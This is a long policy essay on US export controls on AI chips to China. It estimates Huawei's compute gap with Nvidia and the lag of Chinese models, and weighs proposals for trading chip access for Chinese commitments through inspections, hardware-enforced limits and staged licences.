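If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the gap with Nvidia would be much wider. Epoch calculates it by multiplying Nvidia's advantage in usable memory by its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory:

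2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese memory makers would catch up quickly over those two years, but Nvidia's chips would improve so much faster than Huawei's that Huawei's output would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028, a quantity Epoch considers implausible, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's.

These are forecasts from company plans and industry estimates, and Huawei may beat them. ServerNews reports that the company has moved up the release of its Ascend 960DT chip by three quarters, to early 2027. Huawei is also good at linking thousands of weaker chips into one system, which a count of H100-equivalents leaves out. But Nvidia's software usually gets more performance out of each chip, and Huawei would have to exceed the forecast many times over to close the gap.

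Most of this effect comes from limits on chipmaking machines and memory. The Dutch refusal to sell extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines predates the American chip rules of October 2022, so those rules did not cause all of it. The limits on finished chips matter because Chinese output is small. The 879,000 chips Washington had approved for sale to China by May 2026 have at least as much computing power as Huawei's entire production this year. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

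### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual measure of the gap between American and Chinese models is how long ago an American model first scored as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI finds an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, gives six and a half months.

How far behind a model appears depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares the best closed models with models that anyone can download, which include most leading Chinese ones. The downloadable models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with unpublished questions. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which raises a model's scores without improving it much.

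The American lead can amount to many months even when the difference in scores is small. Stanford's AI Index put the lead at 2.7% in the spring of 2026, and The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a later figure from Bloomberg Intelligence. If two models score 90% and 87.6%, the gap is 2.7%, but the better model's developer may have passed 87.6% half a year earlier. The scores have also moved apart since the spring. In November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of that difference comes from a recent change in the index. The article reports that the lag may grow to nine months.

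The United States has about 16 times China's compute but is only half a year ahead in AI. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that compute alone would put China about 13 months behind. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation closes roughly half the gap, as much as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips would. These figures are consistent if each doubling of compute changes the gap by the same number of months. A 16-fold lead is four doublings, so each accounts for about 13 / 4 ≈ 3.3 months, and quadrupling China's compute (two doublings) would save it 6.5 months.

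The same rule gives a rough estimate of how much chip sales would shorten China's lag. Adding the 879,000 approved chips to China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents would raise its compute by 19%, or a quarter of a doubling, and cut the lag by a little under a month. Three million H200s would cut it by a little over two months. The real effect could be larger if one developer got most of the chips, and the rule leaves out the benefit of running more copies of a finished model. Still, the estimate suggests that even a large sale would change the gap between the best models by months rather than years.

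These measurements were also made under controls that leak. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, ChinaTalk reports. The developers could only have rented or smuggled the chips. Stricter controls might therefore have a larger effect, and there is some early evidence of this. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, but a source told Reuters that the new American restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to Lin. American companies were blocking distillation at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from a chip shortage.

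### Military use

Bresnick draws on a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. The military asked for software to coordinate drone swarms, identify targets, track submarines and advise commanders. Some requests named American chips, including restricted ones. Bresnick found no sign that American companies were supplying these chips and thinks the military probably buys them through distributors. DeepSeek's models, which the company trains on American hardware, also appear repeatedly in the documents.

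The procurement requests are good evidence against Jensen Huang's claim that China's military does not want Nvidia's products. They do not show how much the controls hold the military back, because they do not record whether it got the chips or how well the resulting weapons work. Many of the requests were for small sums, and Bresnick notes that some military uses of AI, such as recognising objects in images, do not need advanced chips.

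The known purchases are small too. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies and state-run universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips, often in tiny batches. Harbin Institute of Technology, which Washington had blacklisted for its military ties, bought six A100s. A country with millions of H100-equivalents can find six, or six thousand, for its army whatever the export rules are. The shortage would mostly affect civilian companies, because Beijing can give the army priority.

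The controls could still affect China's military in two ways. If it wants to run large models across all its forces, it may need more chips than Beijing can easily spare. And if the controls make the best Chinese models worse, it will have worse models to adopt. Bresnick regards the controls as a way to delay China's military and buy the Pentagon time. That is plausible, but nobody has published an estimate of that delay in months, though analysts have published such estimates for compute and models. There is therefore much less evidence for the narrow military justification than there is that the controls limit Chinese computing in general.

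### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics say the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to prevent. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* describes chip companies, ministries and local governments working together to improve the whole industry on a shortened timetable, and says domestic chipmaking tools are Beijing's top industrial priority. The Business Times reported that SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9% the day after Washington announced the remote-access rule, because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. A commentator told DW that the limits had forced Chinese developers to be "more creative and efficient". Sacks and Huang add that a ban gives Huawei a protected market.

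Defenders reply that China's drive for its own chip industry began long before 2022. Bresnick argues that pausing the controls would not change China's plans, because its leaders know Washington could cut them off again. The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei cannot take over the market while controls on chipmaking tools limit how many chips it can make. It also argues that Beijing will make sure Huawei has customers whatever chips Washington allows China to buy. China's rationing of the H200 supports this last claim.

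Both sides can be right, since China's drive could have begun before the controls and sped up because of them. The dispute is about what China's chip industry would look like by now without the controls. One way to estimate this would be to compare the chipmaking tools that BIS restricted with similar tools it did not. Suppose Chinese suppliers' share of the home market rose from 10% to 25% for restricted tools and from 10% to 20% for the others. The controls would then account for about 5 points of the 15-point rise for restricted tools: (25 − 10) − (20 − 10).

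Even this comparison would probably understate the effect. BIS chose to restrict tools that Chinese companies find especially hard to make, and Chinese factories have also been replacing unrestricted foreign tools in case Washington bans them next.

Faster growth is also not enough to show that the controls have backfired, because they deprive China of foreign tools and parts in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that they cut China's chip output to a fifth of what it would have been, but that the extra effort raises its yearly growth from 40% to 60%. Output would then take

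ln 5 / ln (1.6 / 1.4) ≈ 12 years

to get back to where it would have been. If growth rose to 100% a year instead, it would take four and a half. The controls could therefore hold China back for years and still leave it with a stronger industry in the end.

### How soon superintelligence arrives

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on when the lead matters most, which is why Sullivan and Feldman tied chip policy to how soon superintelligence arrives. They thought a rival would struggle to copy superintelligence quickly. If so, even a short delay might decide who has it. If AI levels off instead, rivals catch up and a delay of a few months has little lasting value.

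Brookings's case for looser controls is now out of date. It rested partly on the leading models having become hard to tell apart, but Artificial Analysis's scores now show a wide gap between the best American and Chinese models. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns. But steady progress does not show that superintelligence is close. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, but it also sells AI and lobbies for tighter controls.

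If Anthropic is right about 2028, the controls will be most effective when they matter most, since Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. China's extra investment would come too late to help. If superintelligence is fifteen years away, that investment has time to produce results. Huawei plans to start stacking the processing layers of its AI chips in 2030 to make up for SMIC's older process, and China may have its own advanced lithography machines some time after that.

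Even with a firm date, officials would have to decide how much of a lead they need. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Six months may be enough to repair computer networks before China has a model that can attack them as well as Mythos could. It is probably not enough to build a new generation of weapons, unless AI has also made that work much faster.

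When superintelligence arrives also determines which controls do the most for American security. A chip is useful as soon as a data centre installs it, and Huawei can turn imported memory into finished chips within months. Chipmaking tools take years to produce a large supply of chips. If superintelligence arrives by 2028, the limits on chips, memory and remote access will provide most of the security. If it arrives much later, the H200s that China could buy today will be obsolete, and the controls on tools will matter far more.

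## Which conditions and commitments could reassure China

A government has no reason to give way to pressure that it expects to continue whatever it does. Suppose complying with a demand would cost a country *C*, and the pressure costs it *P*. The country expects the pressure to last with probability *q* if it refuses and *p* if it complies. It gains by complying only if

*C* < (*q* − *p*) × *P*.

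If refusal is certain to bring pressure (*q* = 1), but the country sees an 80% chance that the pressure will continue even if it complies (*p* = 0.8), it will give up only things worth less to it than a fifth of the harm the pressure does. If *p* and *q* are equal, it has no reason to comply, however heavy the pressure.

Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) argues that strong countries often face an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make their threats believable also make their promises to stop less believable. He cites counts in which American threats succeeded only 18% to 31% of the time. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein decided that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions on Iraq, and told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

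The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 is a closer parallel to the chip controls. The United States had supplied about 80% of Japan's oil. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly's concluding chapter, recounts that Japan offered significant concessions in August, and President Roosevelt answered with new conditions. In November, when Japan's ambassador was ready to accept a deal, Roosevelt made ten more demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would last whatever they offered, and went to war. Pauly grants that no theory of coercion fully explains that decision. China is much less vulnerable than Japan was, since it makes some of its own chips and can retaliate by restricting minerals, but it has similar grounds for doubting that concessions would bring relief.

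Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a country's strength can make its assurances harder to believe. A stronger country can more easily carry out a threat, but it can also more easily return with another demand. It therefore needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping past bargains. In 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine China demanding that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. The scenario varied whether China or the United States was the stronger power in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam or gone back for more. Chinese strength made China's threats more believable and its promises less so, while a record of restraint made the promises more believable. The respondents were ordinary Americans, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of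 how Chinese leaders judge Washington.

### Why Beijing would doubt an American promise

Washington has never told China what it could do to have the chip controls lifted, so China could not comply even if it wanted to. Pauly's work suggests that stating these conditions would not be enough.

American demands on China overlap, so meeting one might not end the export controls. Pauly finds that South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they signed. Similarly, even if China stopped chip smuggling, Washington could keep the controls because of distillation, surveillance in Xinjiang or military AI.

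US officials may also be unable to keep their promises to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would tighten the controls, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have their own restrictions.

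Concessions can also reveal secrets. If China opened its data centres to inspectors, the inspectors might find smuggled chips, and BIS could then blacklist the owners.

Frequent reversals in US policy make China harder to reassure. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in Biden's White House, called the Trump administration's policy "incoherent" in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast debate *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. McGuire wants strict controls, but a Chinese official who wants none could make the same complaint. On 20 November 2026, less than a year after approving H200 sales to China, Trump said he wanted China to have only "older chips" and would be content for it to have none.

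A day earlier, Trump had told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while both men were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Cebul and colleagues note that a reputation can belong to a leader as well as a state. If Beijing trusts Trump, that trust is of limited use for a commitment that has to outlast his term, which ends in January 2029.

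An assurance could work even if China doubted that the United States meant well. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* sums up the necessary message as "if you comply, I will not harm you", and Pauly finds that even an imperfect assurance can work. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, four years after American and British air power had helped to topple Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up his own programme. The Obama administration had separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, and had secured a law that limited Congress's role in sanctions relief. Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, so Beijing can cite the case both as a reason to bargain and as a warning that a later president may abandon an agreement.

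### What the two governments have discussed

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted Washington to lift export controls, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026). That November, Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

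Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that they had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls had not come up. In *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026), Trivium China inferred that easing them was no longer a top priority for Beijing, which was itself restricting imports of American chips. That fits China's rationing of the H200, though Beijing's protests in November suggest that it still cares a good deal about new restrictions.

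Both governments announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at their September summit in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either side may build. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further and said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

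Accounts of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, conflict. In the Chinese readout, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The readout also said the two sides would draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day without saying what they were. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had reported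 that he opposed worldwide rules, which is compatible with a deal between two countries.

The White House had not published a readout when The Straits Times reported on the summit. The Chinese text includes a shared aim but no commitment on weapons, chips or compute. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to UA.News' *Trump and Xi agreed on human role in military AI decisions*.

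### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in 2023 and changed his mind after visiting China in 2026. In an interview with The Wire China, he said the controls had left China only about six months behind. He did not want the US to give them up unilaterally, but thought that loosening or removing them "would be a trade worth considering" if it secured an agreement to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

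Mallaby's model is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other with nuclear weapons but cooperated to keep them from other countries, because both would have been worse off if the weapons had spread. He thinks Washington and Beijing likewise share an interest in keeping AI that can attack computer networks or help design a biological weapon away from criminals and terrorists. Under the agreement he proposes, each government would review powerful models before release, and neither would let developers publish the weights of dangerous ones.

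His evidence that China would agree is thin. It rests on about 30 conversations over eight days, and his own translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but speed. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith also told him that AI is poorly suited to this kind of treaty, because it is much harder to define a forbidden use of AI than to recognise a nuclear weapon.

Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, rejects any "chips for safety" deal. He wants the talks to cover only extreme risks and to begin with methods of testing models, such as how to organise the teams that try to make a model misbehave. He does not explain in detail why chips should be excluded. One good reason is that a Chinese promise to test models carefully would be much harder to check than a shipment of chips, and if China abandoned the promise, which would be easy to do, the US could not take the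 chips back.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep export controls and China's access to American models out of the talks. They want technical experts to share what they know about risks and safeguards, without either side making its conduct depend on the other's. They take the idea of acting "in parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, and cite the 2024 statements on nuclear weapons as a precedent. Each government kept humans in control of those weapons for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so.

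They would also leave China free to publish its models. They argue that Beijing would see pressure to stop as a disguised way of holding back its industry. This is a serious problem for Mallaby's proposal, because China's leaders could see the main concession he wants from them as another form of containment.

McGuire also wants separate safety talks, but while tightening the controls. He thinks a larger lead would let Washington choose its own AI rules first and then press China to adopt them, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. Responding to a similar argument from Anthropic, Paul Triolo said that openly describing China's progress as illicit and threatening would make technical cooperation harder.

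The November rule unintentionally tested this disagreement. BIS announced it three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI risks, so tighter controls do not automatically end the talks. But the two governments have so far agreed mostly to keep talking, which is easy even during a dispute and requires much less trust than allowing inspectors into data centres.

### The case for conceding only inside an agreement

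Many supporters of the controls say that Washington should treat them like a weapon and give them up only as part of an arms-control treaty. They argue that China will accept limits on AI only if the alternative is a race it expects to lose. Lifting the controls first, they say, would give up that leverage and gain little goodwill, because the diplomatic damage from imposing them is already done.

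The US offer of the H20 in 2025, for which China gave nothing in return, supports this argument. But Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" accompanied the offer, so the episode is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a concession without such an explanation.

The reply is that an agreement needs trust as well as leverage, and trust is scarcer. The United States could still bargain with tariffs, financial sanctions and its alliances if it relaxed some chip controls. Partly undoing a hostile act can also restore some trust, even if everyone knows that whoever did it might change course again. For example, when Trump suspended many of his tariffs in April 2025, share prices recovered much of their loss, although investors had just seen how unpredictable he was.

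Leverage is also useless in a negotiation unless its owner is willing to trade it away. If American officials say that the controls are for bargaining but refuse every trade, Beijing will reasonably treat the controls as permanent. How long Washington can wait to trade depends on whether the controls are becoming more or less effective. McGuire expects them to hurt China more as AI needs more compute, but Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not keep China from developing advanced AI.

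### Promises about the rules themselves

The easiest step would be to publish the purpose of each control and the conditions for lifting it. Yellen promised clear objectives in 2023, but BIS never attached such conditions to the main chip rules. BIS could also help a little by no longer citing "technological superiority" as a reason for controls that it defends as military safeguards. But a government that wanted dominance could easily make the same change in wording, so Beijing would learn more from conditions for lifting the controls if China could meet them.

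BIS already eases restrictions in return for meeting a set condition, on a small scale. It keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose use of American goods it has not been able to check, and a company can leave the list by passing an inspection. In August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese companies and organisations this way. This worked because the demand was narrow and the reward followed directly. Writing such a condition for a whole country's access to AI chips would be much harder.

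Washington could also limit the lead it seeks, for instance by letting China buy any chip two years after its release. This would already allow sales of Nvidia's B200, whose TPP of 36,000 is 1.7 times the ceiling BIS set in January 2026. Later chips would become available on known dates without a new decision in Washington. To limit the lead, the promise would also have to guarantee China a minimum quantity of chips, whereas the January rule sets a maximum of half what American customers receive.

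A government seeking permanent superiority would probably refuse this limit, because it would stop the gap between the best chips from growing. But the limit might not reassure China about AI itself. McGuire thinks a rival 18 to 24 months behind in models could not catch up by putting its AI to use faster. The risk for Washington is that chips already in China would become more dangerous if AI suddenly improved.

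A reciprocal freeze would require less of both sides. The Busan truce was a limited version, in which Washington paused its rule on subsidiaries and Beijing paused its newest mineral controls. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes these steps as part of a "mutual de-escalation". The two governments could go further by agreeing in writing not to add chip or mineral controls for a year. Writing it down would matter because Beijing accused Washington in November of breaking an understanding that neither Chinese ministry identified.

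A freeze on US chip controls is a flawed form of reassurance because the gap between the chips China can buy and the best chips would keep growing while the ceiling on sales stayed the same. A US government that wanted dominance might therefore happily accept a freeze, while one that wanted only security might object because it could not close a new loophole like the one Nvidia used to sell the A800. The agreement could allow rules that restore an earlier limit, after 60 days' notice and a meeting, but the two sides would often disagree about what counts as restoring one.

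### Inspection and conditional access

If the controls exist to keep chips from China's military, Washington could allow sales to civilian buyers who accept inspection. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with sales records and check that the chips were still in the right building, but they could not tell from the hardware whether a model running on it was planning deliveries or missile strikes. The military could also use a model that a civilian company had trained legally.

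Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes checking how chips are used as well as the chips themselves. An auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what for.

Belfield makes these checks part of a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency certified that they regulated advanced AI properly. Unlike the present controls, this would give China a way to qualify. Belfield would begin with a registry of chips, then add random audits and eventually features built into the hardware.

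Beijing would ask who controlled the agency. It would also notice that Belfield wants the United States and its allies to develop advanced AI in a joint project, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of that project's five phases. If China accepted inspection, it might be inspected for years while its rivals pulled further ahead.

### Limits built into the chips

Chips could enforce some of these limits themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a design called FlexHEG, which adds a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and seals both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and can enforce rules and provide outsiders with verifiable information about the chip's work. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device disables itself.

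The two countries could agree that nobody would use more than a set number of operations to train a model unless both had approved the run. The guarantee processors in a data centre would add up the operations and exchange signed totals. They would stop the run at the limit unless they had received signed permission. Inspectors would not need to see the model or its data, and the countries could change the limit later without replacing the chips.

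China would have good reason to worry about hidden functions. The designer of a chip that can enforce a treaty can also make it carry out secret commands, and in 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip that had no treaty enforcement system. Their suspicion is easier to understand given the Chip Security Act before Congress, which would require companies to verify where exported chips are. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think a weakness in the physical enclosure could be even harder to find, because engineers know less about proving that hardware is secure than about encryption.

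One proposal is for the two countries to design the system together and justify every choice to each other. If they could not manage that, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Every instruction would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither country could then secretly falsify a result, but either could disable the other's chips by making its own processor disagree on purpose. The security parts might also add about 10% to a chip's cost instead of 5%.

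Both countries would have to watch the factories too. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart about one device in a thousand at random. If someone had tampered with *n* devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

The chance that sampling finds at least one tampered device is under 10% if there are 100 of them, 63% if there are 1,000, and 95% if there are 3,000. Sampling would work fairly well against a country trying to train a large model in secret, which takes thousands of chips, but it would do little against a spy who needed to break into only one device to steal a finished model.

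Hardware limits would be strong evidence about American aims only if the US also accepted them in its own data centres. Limits only on chips sold to China would be a more precise export control. Even a system that applied to both countries would take years to build, and it would have to account for the millions of AI chips already in use without such limits. China would also have to build the same limits into Huawei's chips.

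### How the designs compare

| Design | Can China observe it? | Would a dominance-seeker refuse it? | Can Washington reverse it? | Security cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published purposes and exit conditions | Yes, except how officials judge compliance | Only if China could realistically meet the conditions | Easily | Low until China meets them |
| Sale of any chip after two years | Yes | Probably | For future sales only | High if AI advances suddenly |
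| Civilian sales with inspection | Mostly, from the licences granted | Probably, if sales were large | For future sales only | Moderate; civilian models can reach the army |
| Reciprocal freeze | Yes | Probably not | Within weeks | Moderate; loopholes stay open |
| Staged release of compute | Yes, at each stage | At the later stages | Yes, if China rents the compute | Low at each stage |
| Hardware limits in both countries | Yes, with a joint design | Yes | With difficulty | Low if it works, high if China defeats it |

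Washington would like every concession to be reversible, but China would learn less about American intentions from a reversible one. A state seeking dominance would give up almost nothing by agreeing to a freeze that ends in a few weeks. China would learn much more from hardware limits in American data centres, partly because they would be so hard to undo. Given Washington's record, reversible steps are the realistic place to start, and each one it kept would help build the reputation for restraint that it lacks.

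### A staged exchange

Rented compute suits a gradual exchange better than H200s do. Beijing has kept most H200s in Hong Kong, whereas ByteDance and Alibaba asked for more than a million of them for their own overseas data centres. BIS can already license such access case by case, and it could make each licence renewable so that access would end if China broke its commitments.

Suppose Washington offered licences in four blocks of 200,000 H100-equivalents, each in return for a step by China. The last column below uses the earlier rough rule that each doubling of China's compute, starting from 4.6 million, cuts its lag by a little over three months.

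| Stage | China's step | How Washington could check | Total extra compute | Total cut in China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists its data centres above 12,000,000 TPP and their chips | Satellite images and sales records | 200,000 | 6 days |
| 2 | Lets inspectors count chips at randomly chosen sites | Serial numbers | 400,000 | 12 days |
| 3 | Tests its leading models for dangerous abilities before release | Joint trials of the tests | 600,000 | 18 days |
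| 4 | Withholds the weights of models that fail | Public releases | 800,000 | 23 days |

To see why stages help, suppose each block is worth 10 to China and each step costs it 6, so that it gains 4 from every completed stage. If China had to take all four steps first, it would gain 16 if Washington delivered and lose 24 if it did not. It should agree only if it put the chance of delivery above

24 / (24 + 16) = 60%.

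In stages, China would lose only 6 if Washington broke its word at the start. The chance would then have to be above

6 / (6 + 16) ≈ 27%.

If Washington waited until the last stage to cheat, China would already have gained 12 and would still come out ahead.

The numbers are invented, and real steps would not be equally hard. The first might be the hardest, because a list of data centres would show the United States what to sabotage in a crisis and which companies had bought smuggled chips. Pauly's research suggests a partial remedy. In 2003, Britain and the United States reassured Libya by privately showing how much they already knew about its nuclear programme, so confessing would reveal little. American officials could likewise share their estimates of China's data centres and promise not to punish companies for chips they declared.

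Washington might also find the blocks of rented compute too large. ChinaTalk's model of large training clusters implies that blocks this size could save China months rather than weeks. Smaller blocks would reduce that risk but give China less reason to take the harder steps.

Either way, China would want assurance that the next block would arrive. BIS can rewrite its licensing policy overnight, and many members of Congress want tighter controls. Obama's negotiators dealt with a similar problem by agreeing on a law that set out when Congress could stop sanctions relief for Iran. An administration that wanted Beijing to take the first step would probably need something similar before making the offer.
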